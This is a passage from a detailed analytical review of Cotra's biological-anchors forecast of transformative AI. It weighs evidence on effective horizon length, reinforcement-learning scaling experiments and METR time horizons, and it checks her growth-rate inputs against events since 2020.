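The genome anchor can also be read in a way that fits this idea, as an estimate of how much an ordinary network has to learn over long horizons rather than a prediction that researchers will build a very compact network. On that reading, the requirement is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, compared with 10³⁸ for the long-horizon anchor. Cotra found this reading more convincing than the compact-network one, but was still somewhat sceptical because researchers had had so little success with meta-learning.

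*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a research summary from Epoch AI, takes the objection further. It argues that plugging the full length of a task into the formula will overestimate the compute, because developers can use transfer or a curriculum of gradually harder tasks. The formula might still work if applied separately to each phase of training. For a language model, that would mean a horizon of one word during pretraining and a longer one when people rate its answers. The author had not tested this approach.

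Transfer also affects how to interpret METR's results. Alexander considers the "seconds" anchor disproved, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But the short-horizon anchor concerns how soon feedback arrives in training. If a system trained mostly on quick feedback can finish an hour-long task, that is evidence that short-horizon training transfers to longer tasks, which supports the anchor. Also, no one has reported training a network of the size the anchor assumes.

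Cotra was at first most sympathetic to the view that long-horizon training would dominate, but became very uncertain. She thought that methods for reducing the horizon to a few minutes would be more plausible by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and that a better model would make short horizons more likely over time, whereas hers kept the weights on different horizon lengths fixed. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gives the potential for short-horizon training as one reason to expect TAI sooner.

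### Dividing a long task into short ones

Long tasks also contain many chances to learn before the final result. Someone learning to run a company can find out within a day whether a customer liked a product, and within weeks whether a new employee is any good. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests that much of the relevant feedback probably comes on timescales much shorter than months or years. Alexander adds that if the average AI lab employee leaves within a year, people working one after another for less than a year each can still do valuable work.

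Cotra anticipated much of this. A model could learn short steps of reasoning, combine many of them to reach a decision, and then learn to produce that decision directly, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from its own searches through possible moves. People could also reward an action immediately if they expect it to pay off later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. Some jobs consist of fairly separate episodes. A venture capitalist studies a company for a few days and decides whether to invest, so a model could learn that part of the work without managing relationships that last for years.

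But people can only reward the right intermediate steps if they know which ones lead to success, which is easy with teeth but hard with an unfamiliar scientific problem. Good checks make a large difference in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the length of software tasks AI systems complete half the time is around 20 times greater when results are easy to verify than it is on METR's set of tasks.

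Dividing up the work is also a skill. A system that can write a website, raise money and interview applicants may not know which of these a new company needs first, or when to abandon a failing plan. AI Futures Project counts these abilities among the "meta-skills" that let people complete projects of almost any length. It expects moving from one-second tasks to one-day tasks to require more new skills than moving from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks. If so, a model might need some long-horizon training to acquire these skills, but longer projects would eventually stop requiring more of it.

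### Whether horizon length can be measured

A forecast that uses the horizon length needs a numerical estimate of it. The intuition is clear enough in simple cases. Balancing a pole on your hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company may take months or years to give it, a difference of up to eight orders of magnitude. But *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes only two ways to get a usable figure, and questions both. Researchers can train models of many sizes on the task and fit a curve, but this takes careful and expensive experiments that even OpenAI has got wrong. Or they can reason about the task's feedback loops, but they don't know how to divide the task into smaller ones or how much each one matters.

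One reader of Cotra's draft was confused even about the units. Cotra defines the horizon in terms of an amount of data but measures it in subjective seconds. Converting between the two is straightforward for text but much less so for data such as a company's accounts.

The Epoch author concluded, with weak confidence, that Cotra's broad distribution was not worth trying to improve, and that forecasters should perhaps lean towards shorter horizons. This criticizes precise estimates more than her approach, since she never claimed to know the horizon to within a factor of a thousand. Her full range covers nine orders of magnitude, or about 16 years of growth at 3.6-fold a year and about nine at 10.7-fold.

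### Whether the horizon multiplies the data

Another reader of the draft asked why the data requirement should rise in proportion to the horizon. Cotra expected proportionality in clean cases. She predicted, for example, that inserting a blank screen after every frame of a video game would double the compute needed for training. She agreed that the relationship might be different in other cases, and said this doubt had probably led her to give more weight both to the short-horizon anchor and to the chance that training needs more compute than any of her anchors allows.

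Theory offers some support for a proportional increase. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* explains that in reinforcement learning, a longer horizon makes it harder to tell which actions deserve credit, so a model needs proportionally more samples to average out the noise.

The total might instead be a sum, as a small experiment has suggested:

samples = a + b × h

Here a is the number of samples the task requires regardless of its horizon, h is the horizon in steps, and b is the number of extra samples required for each step. If a is a million and b is 100, lengthening the horizon from one step to 1,000 raises the total by only 10%, whereas multiplying the number of samples by the horizon would raise it a thousandfold. At a million steps, the total is about 100 times the original instead of a million times.

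The saving is therefore largest when the task is hard to learn and the horizon is moderate. Once b × h is much larger than a, another tenfold increase in the horizon again requires nearly ten times as many samples. The sum is a reason to expect a lower requirement, but nobody knows a or b for a transformative task, so it can't be used to calculate how much lower.

### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett, who had criticised Cotra's hardware trend, and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a forecasting method that relies on neither a comparison with the brain nor an effective horizon length. Their Direct Approach, which Epoch AI published in 2023, starts from how well a language model predicts human text. They reasoned that if a model's writing is indistinguishable from an expert's over the length of a scientific paper, the model can probably do the work of writing such papers.

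The link to compute is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. As compute grows, the loss L falls towards a floor E, which represents the unpredictability of the text itself. The gap between them is also the average evidence per word that an ideal judge gains when trying to tell human writing from the model's. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about

k = ln(100) / (L − E)

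words. A gap of 0.01 gives about 460 words, and a gap of 0.001 gives 4,600. Real people are worse judges than the ideal one, so they need more words, and the approach multiplies k by a "slowdown" factor to allow for this. A forecaster then chooses how long the text must be, works out the gap that corresponds to it, and uses a scaling law to find the compute.

The answer is meant as an upper bound, because a model could transform the economy without being able to pass for a human. But the answer is very sensitive to the slowdown factor. In DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, so making it ten times smaller takes about three million times more compute, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. If human judges need ten times more text than the forecaster assumed, the estimate is too high by those 6.5 orders of magnitude, almost as much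 as the difference between a one-second and a one-year horizon.

Choosing the length of text also brings back part of the problem that Cotra's horizon was supposed to solve. A scientific paper may take an hour to read but report two years of work, and it leaves out most of the failed experiments. A model could learn to write a convincing paper without learning to do the research.

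## Evidence on whether longer tasks need more training compute

Few experiments have tested Cotra's rule that training compute rises in proportion to the effective horizon length. A commenter observes in *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* that studies of how reinforcement learning scales usually keep the task fixed and measure how performance improves with more training. For example, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) used small runs on two video games to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute. This helps in planning a bigger run on the same game, but it doesn't show how much compute a longer game would need.

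### A digit game with an adjustable horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, came closest to a direct test. They trained networks of many sizes on three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy game in which the network labels handwritten digits. Because scores in such games don't rise smoothly with training, they rated each trained network by the least compute with which any network of the same type could reach its score. On this scale, performance followed a power law in network size and amount of play, much as it does for language models.

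Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon only in the digit game. At each step the network sees a random digit, guesses what it is, and gets a reward at once if the guess is right. A guess has no effect on the next digit, so an ideal learner would credit each reward to the guess just before it. They made the learning algorithm spread the credit over earlier guesses as well, using a discount rate of 1 − 2/(h + 1), where h is the horizon in steps and ranged from 1 to 256. At 256, the algorithm has to identify which of a few hundred guesses earned the reward.

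They then counted the guesses a network needed to reach 99% accuracy. The count followed the sum described earlier, a + b × h, and their theory explains why. The variance of the signal that adjusts the network is roughly

variance = S + P × (h + 1/h − 2)

where S comes from the task itself and P from crediting the wrong guesses. The second term is zero when h is 1 and grows almost in proportion to h when h is large. Doubling the number of samples in each update cancels a doubling of the variance, so the samples required follow the same pattern. The fit was worse for larger networks and short horizons. At the very shortest horizons, the number of guesses even fell as h rose, which Hilton and colleagues attribute to poorly chosen settings.

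They conclude that the result supports Cotra's rule for long enough horizons, but they don't know whether b × h outweighs a in any realistic task. They also find that a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times more training on Dota 2 than on the digit game with a horizon of one. Longer horizons could explain the difference, but the two games differ in many other ways.

A reply in *the effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a forum discussion of the paper, points out that the experiment leaves out sparse rewards, which could offset the reduction in training compute that the sum implies. Even an untrained network labels about one digit in ten correctly, so it always has some successes to learn from, whereas a system that fails every attempt at a long project has none.

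### When success is too rare to learn from

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often give a single reward at the end of each attempt. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.9, it succeeds 35% of the time on a 10-step task but about once in 38,000 attempts on a 100-step task.

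*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ratio of signal to noise in this kind of training shrinks as p to the power n/2, where p is the chance of getting each step right and n is the number of steps. Averaging over more attempts reduces noise only as the square root of their number, so the attempts required grow as 1/pⁿ. If p is 0.9, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the attempts required by about 13,000, compared with ten under Cotra's rule.

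Their remedy is to reward intermediate results that also appear in a reference solution. They tested it by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on synthetic maths problems of three lengths, using 400 million tokens (pieces of words) for each method:

| Reward during training | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Final answer only | 68% | 8% | 9% |
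| Progress within each segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |

Rewarding progress made no useful difference on the shortest problems, but at length 16 the model hardly learned without it. The method requires a known solution to compare attempts against, and in this test a second AI model judged how much of that solution each attempt had reached. Unsolved scientific problems have no known solution, so the result supports dividing up long tasks only where someone already knows what counts as progress.

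The same difficulty arises with real software. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects. After 146 training steps, only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and its average reward had fallen from 0.196 to 0.181. Making the training more stable didn't help. A more capable model would start with more successes, so the difficulty depends on the model's ability as well as the length of the task.

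### Starting with short tasks

A curriculum of gradually longer tasks can supply the missing successes. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked primary-school maths problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next problem. A model with 3 billion parameters didn't improve on long chains when trained only on chains of five, only on single problems, or on a random mixture. Gradually lengthening the chains raised its accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training on chains of up to three had already raised its accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, which gave the next stage enough successes to learn from. In the paper's theory, a curriculum makes the number of samples needed grow polynomially with chain length instead of exponentially.

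The same experiment is evidence against the view that short tasks teach everything a model needs. The model solved 83% of single problems, so it should have solved 69% of pairs if its errors were independent. It solved 35%, and further training on single problems raised that only to 39%. Keeping track of earlier results seems to be a separate skill, which is consistent with AI Futures Project's argument about meta-skills.

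In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount of training needed rises with task length. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on logic puzzles and counted the training steps it took to reach 90% accuracy. The number of steps grew as a power of the proof's depth, and the exponent depended on both the logic and the order of training. The last column gives the increase in steps these exponents imply for a proof ten times as deep.

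| Puzzles and training order | Exponent | Increase for ten times the depth |
|---|---|---|
| "If–then" rules only, mixed depths | 1.05 | 11-fold |
| Rules with "and", gradually deeper | 1.33 | 21-fold |
| Rules with "and", mixed depths | 1.70 | 50-fold |
| Rules with "and", deepest only | 2.36 | 230-fold |
| Richest logic, mixed depths | 2.60 | 400-fold |

Cotra's rule corresponds to an exponent of 1, so compute rose more steeply in all of these results than under her rule. But deeper proofs are harder as well as having a later reward, and the horizon in her formula accounts only for the delay. The curriculum result is easier to interpret because it compares different ways of reaching the same depth. It supports the critics who said that applying the formula directly to a long task overestimates the compute, though even with a curriculum, compute rose faster than depth. Transfer to longer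 problems was also limited, as models trained on the richest logic did little better than guessing on proofs about three times as deep as those they had trained on.

Longer attempts also take more compute to run. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) calculates that for very long attempts, this compute grows with the square of the length, because each step draws on everything the model has written so far. To avoid this, it trains on short stretches of reasoning that each start from a summary of the earlier work.

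Some developers now train models directly on long attempts at tasks. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports training research agents on sessions of up to 128,000 tokens with more than 75 tool calls, and found it more efficient to lengthen the sessions in stages. If a session of that length were all text, it would hold about 96,000 words, or seven to nine subjective hours at Cotra's rate of three or four words a second. If the only reward came at the end, the training would fall in her medium-horizon band. Reinforcement learning at that horizon is already possible, at least for networks far smaller than the one she had in mind.

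### What METR's time horizons can test

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take skilled people. METR's announcement mentions Cotra's report in a footnote as earlier work on a similar idea, but METR's time horizon can differ widely from Cotra's effective horizon. If a person needs a day to write a program and an AI writes it in ten minutes, METR counts a day. If automated tests grade each function as the AI finishes it, the effective horizon in training might be only a minute or two. One of the study's main authors has also warned that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, and that the estimates are imprecise.

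Growth in these horizons can still be compared with growth in training compute. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from the revised estimates in METR (2026), and the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Task length at 50% success | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
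| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes | About twice GPT-4's |
| Early Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | No public estimate found |

METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with its current tasks, so the last horizon is only a lower bound. No public compute estimate was found for the other closed frontier models of 2026 either.

If METR's horizon did measure effective horizon length and the models were the same size, Cotra's rule would require GPT-5 to have 61 times GPT-4's effective compute. Physical compute only doubled, so better methods would have had to supply the remaining factor of about 30 in 2.4 years, or 4.2-fold a year. That is far above Cotra's 1.3-fold but well within the range of later estimates of algorithmic progress. For Mythos Preview, the rule would require at least 274 times GPT-4's effective compute. With threefold algorithmic progress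 a year for three years, that would take a training run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly twice the lower bound Epoch AI gives for GPT-4.5.

The overall trend doesn't settle the question either. Since 2023, METR's horizon has doubled every 131 days, or grown about sevenfold a year. Under the strict rule, the horizon could double every 107 days if effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, and every 197 days if it grew 3.6-fold. The measured rate is between the two, so the rise from minutes to hours doesn't refute the rule.

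It doesn't confirm the rule either, because other explanations predict the same kind of growth. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives one in which a model completes longer tasks simply because it makes fewer mistakes at each step. If it fails each step independently with a small probability ε, it has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 690 at 0.1%. Errors usually fall as a power of compute, so the horizon grows exponentially when compute does, without any training on long tasks. The results from Motwani and colleagues count against the assumption that errors are independent, but not against the idea that reliability contributes to longer horizons.

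*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also links METR's horizon to compute without using feedback delays. Its model assumes that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and implies that horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's compute projections, AI would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than it would on the simple trend.

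Several things besides training compute also changed between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview:

- METR's own revision in January 2026 lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. That alone increased the ratio between them by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6.
- *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of the tasks take people between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Most of these involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning, which developers can target in training.
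- Newer models reason at length before answering, and Astral Codex Ten dates a bend in METR's trend to the arrival of this technique in about 2024. Extra compute at run time can lengthen the tasks a model completes without any change to its training.
- Reinforcement learning improved too. Measures of algorithmic progress based on test scores already include some of its benefits, so using them to explain the longer horizons is partly circular.

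### An experiment that could decide it

A better test would change only the delay before feedback. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* proposes taking one concrete task and comparing several training methods, or several rewards with different horizons. Researchers could do this with software tasks that have automated tests, showing a model the results after 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 actions. The tasks, the starting model and the compute allowed per attempt would stay the same. One group of models would train with the long delay from the start, while another would train with quick feedback first. Researchers would measure the total compute each group needed to reach the same success rate under the long delay, and repeat the test with models of several sizes.

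If a model already trained on quick feedback still needed nearly a thousand times the compute to learn tasks with a thousand times the feedback delay, Cotra's long-horizon anchor would deserve more weight. If it needed only two or three times as much, most of what it needed would have transferred from the earlier training, and the short-horizon anchor would be the better guide.

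## The forecast checked against events since 2020

Nobody has run that experiment, so the compute requirement central to Cotra's forecast remains untested. Her forecasts of spending, prices and algorithmic progress are easier to check, because six years have passed since she made them.

The most detailed check is John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, extends Cotra's framework by letting AI speed up AI research. It forecasts AGI, which Davidson defines as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Crox compared Davidson's inputs with trends Epoch AI had since measured, and Astral Codex Ten extended the comparison to Cotra's model.

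### Forecast and observed growth

The table gives yearly multiples, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year. Cotra's figures follow from her halving and doubling times, and Davidson's from his model's original settings. Crox and Alexander took the observed figures from Epoch AI.

| Input | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | About 2.5 |
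| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | Very slow growth | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | No separate figure |
| Physical compute | 1.9 | About 2 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Total effective compute | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.7 to 12 |

Crox's observed totals are higher than Alexander's, and longer training runs may explain part of the difference. Crox notes that the yearly factors Epoch AI estimates for spending (2.6) and price (1.35) don't fully account for its factor for physical compute (4.6). Their product is only 3.5, and runs that lengthened about 1.3-fold a year would account for the rest.

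Alexander also seems to make a mistake in Astral Codex Ten. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get "3.6x better every year", but their total was about 2.5, so their error was larger than his sentence implies. The 3.6 matches his figure for observed growth in physical compute, which he multiplies by threefold algorithmic progress to get an observed total of 10.7, correct apart from rounding. His own estimate that the forecast has to cross twelve orders of magnitude supports the lower figure. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that takes 30 years from 2020 and gives Cotra's median of 2050, whereas 3.6-fold growth would take 22 years and give 2042.

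He blames the error mainly on algorithmic progress and thinks the forecasters were "pretty close" on spending and prices. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for a little under 60% of the gap between 2.5 and 10.7 in the table. Slower growth in physical compute accounts for the rest, so algorithms were the largest error but not the only important one.

The yearly rates understate Cotra's spending forecast, however, because her 1.4 applies only after 2025. She expected spending to surge first, with the largest training run costing $1 billion in 2025. At her forecast price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 4,000 times Alexander's round figure for GPT-3 and would take growth of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure was therefore very close, although she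 made it five years ahead and before ChatGPT set off the investment boom. One reader of Alexander's essay had dismissed her spending forecast because he didn't believe debt investors would pay for data centres on that scale, and he later admitted he had been wrong.

### How the corrected inputs give 2030

According to Crox, Davidson's original model implied that AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. (Alexander gives 2043 for AGI.) When Crox used Epoch AI's faster growth rates, the date moved to late 2034. Lowering the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, measured in 2022 methods, moved it to 2032 alone and to late 2028 when combined with the faster growth. Crox then built three scenarios by hand. Growth continues at its current rate in the aggressive scenario and slows in the other two. The scenarios' dates range from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

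Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but those alone bring it forward to 2034. The rest of the shift comes from Crox's judgement of what AI could do in late 2024. He guessed that the best systems could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. He also estimated that training them took about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, partly by inferring their size from what developers charged to use them. He then applied Davidson's "FLOP gap", the increase in training compute that takes AI from automating a few tasks to automating all of them. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* calls this the model's most important parameter. Davidson's central estimate is six orders of magnitude from 1% to 100%. Starting from 2.5% leaves about 5.3 orders of magnitude, which puts full automation at 2 × 10³² effective FLOP.

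*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that Davidson took his original requirement from the same method as Cotra's anchors. Crox replaced that requirement with an extrapolation from existing systems, so his date of 2030 is not evidence for the biological figures.

Cotra could have arrived at a date close to current forecasts by changing only the growth rates and keeping her anchors. If the largest training run of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, effective compute was about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Her medium-horizon median, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, is 5.4 orders of magnitude higher, and effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would reach it by about the beginning of 2031.

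This calculation assumes that recent growth continues for more than five years after 2025. Crox cites an estimate that training GPT-4.5 cost $400 million. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, one training run would cost roughly $50 billion to $100 billion by 2031, which is still below Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP. Energy may be a tighter limit. Crox expects it to become a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ physical FLOP, which training runs would reach in about 2030 if their compute grew 3.6-fold a year.

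Alexander notes that Crox's date "matches the current vibes". The match is only with current opinion, because no transformative system has arrived to test either forecast. A reader asked how anyone could already say that a forecast for 2043 had failed. Alexander replied that this was a judgement call, based on an input now known to be wrong.

Current opinion is not independent of the model either. Kokotajlo has said that Cotra's report was one of the main reasons his forecast moved from around 2050 to around 2030, because the model gave around 2030 when he entered his preferred values. Forecasters who share a framework and a set of trends will tend to agree even if the framework is wrong. The absence of TAI so far is also a weak test, because Cotra put less than a tenth of her probability on requirements below 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

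### One bad input or a bad method

Alexander thinks Cotra built a sound model but spoiled it with one bad estimate. She expected AI to improve mainly through more compute, with better algorithms multiplying the effect of that compute. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that her "bet on progress being smooth and measurable has mostly paid off". He told one reader that he would give the report 95% if it were a set of maths problems.

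A critic answered that forecasts should be judged by whether they were correct, and that Cotra's was bad by this standard and Yudkowsky's much better. The critic thinks the hard part is estimating how much compute AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. The evidence so far doesn't show that she did. Her growth rates were wrong, and correcting them alone moves the date by about 20 years. Nobody will know how accurate her compute estimate was until someone builds a transformative system, or fails to build one with far more compute than she thought necessary.

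Yudkowsky's forecast is also hard to score because he never named a median year. If TAI arrives in 2031, Cotra will have given a 10% chance to its arriving by then, which is a poor result but a measurable one. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with a different argument, that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning paid off quickly or because people would find something better. Alexander thinks deep learning has paid off quickly, but Yudkowsky had suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. If AI does arrive early, he will have been right about the date, but through the route he thought less likely.

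A less charitable explanation is that Cotra more or less settled on her conclusion in advance, based on what sounded reasonable. One commenter suggested that if she had got algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted some other input to compensate. He attributed this to the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not to deceit. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to adjust the forecast, because there was only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and even rounding its figure up would have given a date that was much too late.

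Cotra could also have chosen a faster rate. The study, by Hernandez and Brown, gave a halving time of six months for translation, which implies fourfold progress a year, compared with threefold in the table. A forecaster who wanted an early date could have used that figure to defend one. This makes the commenter's explanation possible, but it isn't evidence that Cotra was aiming for 2050.

### Whether reasoning models changed the scaling relation

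Yudkowsky had also predicted that researchers would find new approaches that no one could treat as a multiplier on compute. Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander finds no such shift by 2026. He considers reasoning models, which spend more compute at run time, too small a change to count, and points out that they affected something Cotra wasn't measuring.

The critic thinks GPT-5 is exactly the kind of case Yudkowsky meant. Its training used only about twice as much compute as GPT-4's, whereas the industry trend of 3.6-fold growth a year would have meant about 20 times as much.

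The critic also argues that reasoning changes how the compute needed grows. Suppose a developer makes a network s times as large and trains it on s times as much data. Training then takes s² times as much compute, and each answer takes s times as much. If the larger model also writes s times as much text before answering, each answer takes s² times as much. A developer can therefore use far more compute per answer than the model's size alone would require.

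Another participant in the discussion accepted that reasoning had produced about two years of progress almost for free, but doubted that this could continue, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. He also estimated that the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than ordinary training on text, and he thought its benefits had been narrower than people expected. He thought Cotra was wrong, but that her error did not undermine her method.

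Cotra's framework can accommodate reasoning, though not neatly. She measured the compute needed to run a model in FLOP per subjective second, so a model that thinks for longer uses more subjective seconds at the same rate. But longer thinking may allow a smaller network to do the same work. In her worked example, a network one-tenth the size needs about 60 times less training compute, so reasoning could lower the training requirement substantially. A forecaster would then have to ask whether people can afford to run the system as well as train it.

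The critic is right that reasoning models explain much of the progress since GPT-4, and that a graph of training compute alone wouldn't show it. But the gain looks modest compared with the distance in Cotra's forecast. One published estimate of the gain is about tenfold, which equals a year of growth at the observed rate. Reasoning models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, and the critic concedes that they don't feel like as big a shift as the move to transformers.

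Events since 2020 can't settle part of the dispute, because almost any improvement can be counted as algorithmic progress after it has happened. Yudkowsky's prediction would be clearly right if new systems could do something that 2020 methods could not do with any amount of compute, but nobody has trained a large enough model with 2020 methods to find out.

### What became of mixture of experts

Yudkowsky gave the mixture of experts as an example of an innovation that might upset Cotra's estimate, and it has become common despite his doubts. The comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists the techniques in recent open models, including networks with as many as 384 experts that use only a fixed number of their parameters for each piece of text.

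The saving in compute has been useful but small. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a guess of about threefold, including the refinements in DeepSeek-V3. A threefold gain is one year's progress at the observed rate. At Cotra's rate of 1.3-fold a year, it would take about four years, so one technique provided much of the algorithmic progress she expected between 2020 and 2025.

Mixture-of-experts models cause a problem for Cotra's formula. She estimated a network's parameter count, P, from the FLOP it uses each second, assuming that every parameter takes part in each pass. A mixture of experts might have 30 times more parameters for the same number of FLOP. If P counts all of them, and the number of samples grows as P to the power 0.8 as in her worked example, the formula gives a training compute requirement about 15 times larger, even though developers use the technique to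 save compute. The formula gives a sensible answer only if P counts just the parameters in use. Yudkowsky had warned that quantities such as the parameter count might stop applying. He was partly right, although this small change of definition fixes the problem.

### Whether a date in the 2050s is still plausible

According to Astral Codex Ten, current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and only people who expect the present approach to AI to fail give later dates. This is wrong as a description of expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting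 contests.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the overall median is later than 2050. Cotra's model gave TAI a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The 2026 panel's forecast for AGI was therefore slightly more cautious than her 2020 forecast for TAI.

The two events are different, though, because the panel's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Cotra would count an automated scientist as transformative. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

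Other late forecasts come from people who study these trends closely. *Links for 2025-04-19* (2025) includes an interview with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away", which implies the mid-2050s. Alexander says that researchers at Epoch AI are trying to predict when AI will automate the entire economy, and that they expect the last few difficult tasks and human reluctance to delay this. Those delays could slow automation even if deep learning continues to succeed.

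*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, comes from forecasters at the other extreme. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Eli Lifland's median for the full automation of coding is in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. Kokotajlo's median is 2029, with superintelligence about one year later. Automating coding is much less demanding than automating every profession, so these dates would differ from the panel's even if everyone agreed about the pace of progress. *AI 2027* also predicted that the best score on a set of software problems would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

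Cotra's framework is another way to judge the 2050s. In the calculation above, effective compute reaches her medium-horizon median in 2031. If growth then slows sharply, to 1.5-fold a year each for physical compute and algorithms, as in Crox's conservative scenario, each further order of magnitude takes 2.8 years. Effective compute would reach the long-horizon median of 10³⁸ FLOP in about 2041 and the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ in about 2050.

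With corrected growth rates, someone who accepts Cotra's anchors can put the affordable training run in the 2050s only by giving most weight to the evolution anchor or to "none of these", or by expecting growth to slow even more. Cotra gave those two options a combined weight of 20%. Alexander is therefore right that the 2050s are no longer a reasonable median for her model. People who doubt the anchors, or who expect years of delay between an affordable training run and an automated economy, can still defend a date in that decade.

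## Whether the critics changed the model or its authors' views

Correcting the growth rates in Cotra's model moves its median to about 2031, and her own median has moved nearly as far. Most of her critics had urged earlier dates, but they do not necessarily deserve the credit, because the published report, its authors' forecasts and Open Philanthropy's funding did not all change at the same time or for the same reasons.

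The report itself hardly changed. The forum post that announced it is still titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, and there is no sign of a later edition with new anchors or weights. Cotra invited readers to estimate the model's inputs themselves, and worked with Ought, the organisation behind the forecasting platform Elicit, to let them see one another's estimates. Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo each worked out dates from their own inputs, but she didn't issue a new version based on theirs.

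### Cotra's reasons in 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her personal median for TAI from 2050 to about 2040, and her 10% date from about 2032 to about 2026. Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. By Bayes' rule, this means she judged what she had learned since 2020 to be about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

The table lists her reasons. The first seven are roughly in her order of importance, and she thought they were much stronger than the last two.

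| Reason | Effect on the date | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research may be enough to transform the world | Earlier | Rethinking, after discussions with Shulman, Christiano and others |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Earlier | Rethinking, after discussions with Shulman, Kokotajlo and others |
| A brain-sized language model deserves its own anchor | Earlier | Her own rethinking |
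| Investment and AI tools can speed up research | Earlier | A point from Shulman, developed by Davidson |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Earlier | New results |
| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters expected | Earlier | New results |
| A dollar bought nearly ten times more compute in 2020 than she had assumed | Earlier | A correction to her own input |
| Large networks need more data than she had assumed | Later | New results |
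| Language models had found few serious commercial uses | Later | New observations |

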